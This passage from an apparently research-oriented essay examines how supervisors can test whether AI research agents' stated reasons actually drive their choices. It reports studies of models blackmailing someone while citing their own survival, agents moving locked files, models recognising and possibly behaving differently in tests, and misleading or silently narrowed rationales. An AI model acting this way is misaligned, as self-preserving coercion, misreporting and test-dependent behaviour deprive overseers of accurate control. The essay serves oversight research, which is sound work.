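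The prediction test can be easier for some explanations than for others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge of their own version. They derived the predictions from each explanation, so one that mentioned only a few obvious behaviours might have faced easier tests than one that described a whole strategy. Testing every rationale on the same 100 pairs removes that advantage. The supervisor should also test a rationale that a different model wrote for the same choice. Mayne and colleagues found that such rationales provided most of the benefit, so a rise from 70 to 79 may have little to do with the agent's knowledge of itself.

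### Changing the reasoning

These tests all change what the agent reads. A developer who can edit the text the agent writes while choosing can also test whether the choice depends on that text. CIR does this by cutting the reasoning short.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tried this with an agent based on GPT-4o. The method inverts a step in the agent's reasoning, lets the agent continue from there, and measures how similar the new final answer is to the original:

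faithfulness score = 1 − similarity of the two answers

Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answers are nearly identical despite a serious contradiction in the reasoning, and calls this "reasoning theater". By this measure, the agent failed on 96% of science questions, 92% of general-knowledge questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the altered reasoning began by denying that humans cause climate change, but the agent gave almost the same answer.

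The paper's evidence is too thin for that conclusion. It describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 reasoning traces. The rates by subject can't all come from those 30, since a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% at least 12 more, for a total of 35. Khanzadeh, who also worked alone, tested one agent and edited only the first step of its reasoning. The questions were often about well-known facts.

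The agent could also correct the planted error, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view. An agent that does this may be relying heavily on its reasoning, because the correction is part of the reasoning. For example, if a developer changes the research agent's notes to say that the citation data don't exist, and the agent checks, finds the data and keeps its choice, it has done what a good researcher would do.

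*Thought Branches* offers a better way to remove a reason. It studied a scenario in which models decide to blackmail someone and sometimes write that their own survival comes first. The researchers deleted each such sentence and had the model rewrite everything after it, 100 times. If the idea reappeared, they deleted it again until it no longer came back. Sentences about survival took only about one to four rounds to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The stated motive therefore did little to produce the blackmail, at least in the four models tested.

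The study also found that inserting sentences written by a person or copied from another model into the reasoning had small, unstable effects. Replacements the model generated itself, in the same context, had larger effects. Khanzadeh's inverted steps may have changed few answers partly because the agent would never have written them.

Agents can depend on their reasoning when they have to work something out. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small Qwen models to archive files without moving any locked ones. They had each model reason about two versions of a task that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B worked on the locked version with reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so with the reasoning it had written for the locked version. The other model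 moved the locked file in 41 of 104 cases when given the swapped reasoning.

In a harder version, where the lock had changed since the start, the swap had little effect on the second model. When the researchers edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one case, so the models seem to have followed the plan as a whole. A developer who deletes "They will give a measurable result sooner" might likewise see no change, because the rest of the argument still leads to the citation tools. The developer would learn more by having the agent reason about a version of the project where the tools take a year, then pasting all of that reasoning into the original prompt.

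Choosing a research direction probably falls between these cases. The agent may start with a strong preference, as it does with a well-known fact, but it also has to combine details it has never seen together.

### Choices that take days

An agent that works for a week may never face a clear choice between two options. It reads papers, runs small experiments and drops ideas, and hundreds of these steps may come before it writes "We will build citation tools". A supervisor who edits the final prompt therefore tests only the last step.

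A supervisor can go back to an earlier point in an agent's run if the system saved its state. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents by deleting one document from the results at one step and replaying the run from there, keeping everything before the deletion the same. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) edits a suspect step in a scientific agent's run and resumes the run to find which step caused an error. If a research agent says that a particular review paper convinced it to build citation tools, the supervisor could remove that paper from the search where it first appeared and see which direction the agent then chooses.

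She could compare the final directions, but not the steps in between. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let it continue. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the runs were already on different parts of the website. After that, a difference between the runs might come from the edit or from anything that followed it.

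Runs also differ when nothing is edited. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents and found that repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. Setting the models to pick the most probable token each time didn't make the runs repeatable. Rastogi's models repeated every choice, but they were giving short answers to a single prompt.

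The differences can change a study's conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents test the same hypothesis on the same data in nearly 5,000 runs across three datasets. Even among the 3,303 runs that passed an automated audit, agents often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, because they had analysed the data in different but defensible ways. A research agent might truthfully say it chose the citation tools because a small experiment went well. In another run, it might analyse the same experiment differently and choose expert approval.

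The supervisor therefore needs many runs of both the original and the edited version. Suppose the agent picks the citation tools in 80% of ordinary runs and 60% of runs without the review paper. By a standard calculation, she needs about 80 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each research question, 160 full runs would cost $480,000. Replaying only the steps after the deletion would cost less, but still too much for routine testing of whole projects. She would do better to save the agent's state at major decisions and test those decisions.

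It is also hard to edit a research proposal and keep it coherent. If the supervisor writes that the citation tools will take a year, but leaves in the prompt a statement that the data and code are ready, the agent may ignore the new estimate or treat it as a mistake. To make the project consistent, she would have to change the budget and staffing too, and then she wouldn't know which change mattered. She can partly address this by rewriting both the original and the edited proposal in the same style, as Trehan and Chopra did with their options, so that the edit doesn't stand out. Someone who doesn't know which version is which could then check that both make sense.

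An odd proposal could also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The probability that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The benchmark measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they then behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on that question, including a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are being tested and an experiment that trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

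An agent might follow its stated reasons more closely in a test than in ordinary work. If it recognised that the supervisor had supplied the six experts to check its consistency, it might switch to expert approval for that reason alone. She can reduce this risk by making the edits in logs from real projects and testing each version in a fresh conversation. She can also wait for a real change, such as experts becoming available on a project, and check whether the agent's next choice fits its stated reason, although other things about the project will usually have changed too.

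## When is a stated reason good enough to steer research by?

Testing a stated reason takes time and money, so a supervisor won't test every one. How she plans to use a reason determines whether she needs to test it. People still seem to make the largest decisions themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The assessment found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. But agents already make many smaller decisions during long runs, and the people who receive the results have to act on the reasons the agents give.

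### Approving, redirecting and forecasting

Suppose the research agent proposes the citation tools, saying "they will give a measurable result sooner." The supervisor can use that reason to approve or veto the proposal as long as it is sound, even if it isn't what caused the agent's choice.

She may instead want to redirect the agent by changing a premise, for example by making expert approval just as quick to test. This works only if the prospect of an early result made the difference to the agent's choice, so here the stated reason has to be causally faithful.

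Or she may want to forecast what the agent will choose on its next ten projects, so that she can decide how much to delegate. For that, the stated reason has to predict the agent's choices, which it can do without causing them.

The most likely mistake is to check a reason for one purpose and then rely on it for another. A reason's soundness is the easiest thing to check, because that requires only ordinary facts about the project. A supervisor who has confirmed that the tools will give an early result may feel that she understands the agent, and may delegate the next ten choices to it, even though she has learned very little about the agent from checking the tools.

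### Is a good argument enough?

One could reply that faithfulness doesn't matter as long as people can check the argument on its merits. Research already largely works this way. A grant reviewer judges whether a study is worth funding, whatever the applicant's private motives. Checking the merits also requires no access to the model and no repeated runs, and it catches bad reasons that the agent reports faithfully.

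This seems right for a single approval, but the merits often don't settle which direction to take. Suppose an agent considers 20 candidate directions each month and proposes one. Eight have a defensible rationale, and of these, four are technical projects and four involve working with people. The agent has an unstated preference for technical work, so it proposes one of the technical projects and gives a sound argument for it. The supervisor checks the argument and rightly approves.

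The same thing happens every month, and after a year the laboratory has 12 technical projects and none that involve people. If the agent had no preference between the two kinds, the chance of 12 technical projects in a row would be 1 in 4,096. Each month the supervisor asks whether the proposed direction is good enough, but doesn't ask why the agent passed over the other seven. Every approval is justified, yet the agent's unstated preference determines the research programme.

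The preference might be harmless, or even useful if the agent is better at technical work. But the supervisor would want to know about it, because she may have reasons for a more varied programme.

She could ask the agent to compare all eight directions. This would help, but if they are close on their merits, the agent can sway the comparison with small changes of emphasis. A safer method would be for the agent to submit all eight defensible directions and for her to choose one, or even draw one by lot. The agent's preference would then no longer determine which direction is chosen, though it could still affect which 20 candidates the agent considered.

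### Comparing many choices with the stated criteria

An unstated preference that no single proposal gives away may be obvious across many. Suppose the agent says that it chooses directions for early results, low cost and novelty. The supervisor takes 30 past decisions and gives the defensible directions from each one to a colleague, who doesn't know what the agent chose. The colleague scores them on the agent's three criteria and names the best. The results here are invented:

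| Best direction by the stated criteria | Agent chose it | Agent chose another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Involves people | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The agent chose the direction that scored best on its stated criteria in 19 of 30 decisions. Random picks from eight directions would have matched about four times, so the criteria look informative. But the agent followed them much more often when they favoured a technical project (16 of 18 decisions) than when they favoured a project with people (3 of 12). If the type of work made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 800 comparisons, by Fisher's exact test.

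That still doesn't prove that the agent dislikes working with people. The colleague may have underestimated how long such projects take, or the agent may have been avoiding the delay of an ethics review, a respectable reason that it didn't mention. The supervisor can use the table to decide where to run a counterfactual test. Matton and colleagues similarly designed their measure to show in what ways explanations are unfaithful, as well as how unfaithful they are.

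Zhong and colleagues collected 90,000 proposals that suggest how strong such leanings can be. They divided each proposal into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and had a language model check whether similar proposals from the same group shared each part. Their diversity score is the share of a typical proposal that none of the similar proposals matched, with more weight on parts that human papers rarely share. Human papers on automated research scored 87.5%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, scored 12.9% when it was free to choose any direction in that field.

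A supervisor who read Gemini's proposals one at a time couldn't tell how narrow the whole collection was. Many of the proposals may have had reasonable motivations, though the study didn't examine the agents' reasons. When the researchers assigned topics and let agents read proposals from earlier rounds, the score rose to 63.3%, so a supervisor could counter some of the narrowness by setting topics herself.

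### A different standard for explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They are sceptical of the usual faithfulness tests, in which researchers change a model's input and check whether its output changes. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Models also react to trivial edits, such as a missing comma. And a model may still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expressed a feeling, because it relies on what it learned in training.

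Repeating each run and adding control edits answers the first two objections, and the better tests already include both. The third objection is weaker than it looks because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, one can read such behaviour as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

Their proposal works well for approving a direction. They want models to argue for different points of view while people make the decision. In medicine, for example, a model would set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. A supervisor with eight defensible directions could have a different model argue for each and pick one. The arguments would only need to be good, because no agent's preference would determine the choice.

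Under the proposal, an explanation used to redirect an agent still needs to be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". A supervisor who recruits experts because the agent complained about not having them is acting on its explanation, but she has wasted her effort if the lack of experts didn't affect the agent's choice.

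Forecasting fits less well because Herrewijnen and colleagues leave out simulatability (whether an explanation helps someone predict the model), which they consider rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They do recommend experiments comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, on measures such as accuracy, workload and the number of harmful overrides. Someone could add a forecast of the agent's next choice to those measures. But their opinion paper includes no experiments, so it offers no evidence that explanations written to be actionable lead to better research decisions.

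### When reasons make people trust an agent

People who use research agents want to see the agents' reasons. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for a few minutes to more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what their agents had chosen and why. One had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

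All 12 participants delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant and productive for their question. When one participant's agent laid out several options with an explicit rationale, the participant followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. Another participant became less willing to hand over long tasks after decisions he couldn't see had caused him problems.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a run as a tree. The branches include directions that the agent postponed or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat log. Their median rating for how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, although the ordinary log also listed the abandoned directions. Six of them later used Atlas for about a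 week. One had thought from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

A tool like this helps people check whether a reason is sound. It doesn't test whether the recorded reason determined the choice. The ratings measured how well people felt they understood the agent, not whether they judged its work more accurately. If researchers delegate more when decisions look relevant, a tidy tree of invented reasons could also lead them to delegate more.

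Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how different explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each person eight science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were correct. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

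| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

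Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The traces made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but with roughly 100 judgements in each cell, that could easily be chance. The 7-point fall when people saw both sides could easily be chance too, but it is promising and would be easy to test with research proposals.

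The last column matters more for faithfulness. Participants were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument afterwards. They were least likely to say so about the trace that DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering. Their sense of understanding seems to have depended on how readable the text was rather than on whether it was connected to how the model got its answer.

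Other studies suggest that people sometimes notice unfaithful explanations but often don't, so their reported trust is a poor guide to whether the reasons are real. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants played a news reporter looking for a headline. Deliberately unfaithful explanations lowered their trust when they ranked the responses, but according to Palod and colleagues, the difference disappeared when they saw each response in isolation, which is how a supervisor usually reads a rationale. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of an accurate classifier reported similar trust whether its explanations were informative or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were informative. Adding explanations to that classifier reduced trust, so visible reasons don't always make people more trusting.

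### Commitments made in advance

A supervisor can put more trust in an agent's stated reasons if the agent writes down its criteria before it sees the candidate directions. This is stricter than asking for reasons before the final choice, because a model that has read the options may already have settled on one. The criteria also have to be specific enough to rule out some directions, as "a measurable result within six weeks" does. "Scientific importance" can justify almost any direction. Someone other than the agent should then score the candidates, since an agent that already favours one direction might rate it generously on every criterion.

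The agent can also state what it expects and what would make it stop. In the original project, the trained agent scored 44.9% on paraphrased questions. Before starting on the citation tools, the research agent might write, "The tools will raise this to 50% within two weeks. If they don't reach 47%, I'll switch to expert approval." Suppose the score after two weeks is 46%. If the agent keeps working on the tools and finds new merits in them, the prospect of an early result wasn't what kept it working on them. It may have a good excuse, such as a bug in the scoring program, but it should record the excuse before it sees any more results.

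If the agent does switch, the evidence is less clear. It may have switched because it was really aiming for an early result, or because it read the commitment in its notes and followed it as an instruction. The difference may not matter much to a supervisor who wants to steer the work, because the written condition now governs the project, whatever caused the original choice. She can also have the system stop the run automatically when the score misses the threshold, so that enforcing the condition doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

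Kanke tested commitments of this kind, but not to find out whether agents' reasons were faithful. Each agent read a recent paper on language processing and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it registered a hypothesis and a numerical threshold and estimated the probability that the result would pass. It also ranked the five. Six models produced 415 experiments this way. A separate agent attempted all of them, including the ones ranked last, and three language models judged the results.

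The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably better than forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that was given the paper and the registrations but none of the agent's reasoning. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favorite experiment more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment each agent had written down first. A supervisor who reads a persuasive case for an agent's top-ranked experiment should bear that in mind. However, seven papers is a small sample, and the agents had little at stake in the ranking because they knew all five experiments would run.

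The threshold for passing a test also needs scrutiny. On one of the papers, four agents or teams of agents proposed to test whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but three proposals had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. An agent that wanted to continue with its favourite direction could set a threshold it was almost sure to pass, so the supervisor should agree on the threshold before the work begins.

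Ordinarily, only the chosen direction gets a trial, so nobody finds out whether the agent was right to call the alternative slower or less promising. Kanke's short experiments are also worth copying for this reason. Each ran for at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. With experiments this small, a supervisor could run pilots of some rejected directions and compare the results with what the agent had said about them.

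### What a 7% error rate would mean

Commitments don't cover every decision, so the supervisor should also run counterfactual tests on a random sample of decisions. She should draw the sample after the agent has made its decisions, so that it can't prepare for the ones she will check. If she tested only the decisions that look suspicious, she would learn little about the rest, and the most misleading rationales may look normal.

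Mayne and colleagues found that around 7% of explanations from frontier models led all five observers to the wrong prediction. At that rate, if an agent explained 200 decisions, about 14 of the explanations would be misleading, and the supervisor wouldn't know which. If the errors were independent, the number would usually fall between 7 and 21.

How much this matters again depends on what she does with the reasons. If she approves each direction only after checking its merits, a misleading rationale needn't lead to a bad approval. If she tries to redirect the agent in 20 of the 200 cases by changing a premise it cited, she should expect misleading rationales alone to make one or two attempts go wrong. The remaining 93% of rationales aren't all faithful either. Some will mislead only some readers, and others will tell her nothing useful.

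Checking a random 20 of the 200 would probably turn up at least one misleading rationale, provided that the test recognised it:

| Misleading rationales | Expected number in 200 | Chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 35% |
| 7% | 14 | 78% |
| 15% | 30 | 97% |

Even if all 20 passed, she couldn't be confident that the rate of misleading rationales was low. If 26 of the 200 were misleading, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

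There are several reasons to doubt that the 7% applies to research agents, whose rate could be higher or lower. Mayne and colleagues found that results varied by subject. They relied mostly on yes-or-no predictions, and they say that extending their measure to free text is still an open problem. A research proposal gives an agent far more room to make a case that leaves out the real cause. The agent may also have an incentive to do so if training rewarded persuasive proposals, whereas Mayne and colleagues' tasks gave models no clear reason to misreport. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that faithfulness tests rely on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary by task or model.

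The errors may not be independent, either. If they all come from an unstated preference for technical work, they will cluster in the decisions where a technical project competed with one that involved people. Suppose there were 28 such decisions and the agent gave a misleading reason in half of them. The error rate would still be 7% of the 200, but every error would push the programme in the same direction. A random sample of 20 would include only about three of these 28 decisions, so the supervisor should take extra samples from any group of decisions where she suspects a preference. Close calls may also deserve extra checks, since Mayne and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that explanations tended to be more informative when the model expressed more confidence in its answer.

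### Looking beyond the written reasons

The supervisor can also save the agent's reasoning traces, which often mention influences that its final answers leave out. But she shouldn't rely on them alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and treats such monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

A developer with access to the model's internal activations could look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. For example, if a probe could predict the agent's choices before the agent started reasoning, the written arguments would be less likely to have decided those choices. To learn what did decide them, the developer would have to find a feature that tracks something like technical work, weaken it, and see whether the choices change. An outside supervisor who uses a company's model over the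 internet usually can't run these tests and would need the company or an auditor to run them.

Somebody would also have to explain the findings to her. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could put this kind of technical evidence into plain words, but warn that a model may leave out causal claims or invent new ones. They recommend a fixed format for the explanation and a separate step to check it against the evidence.
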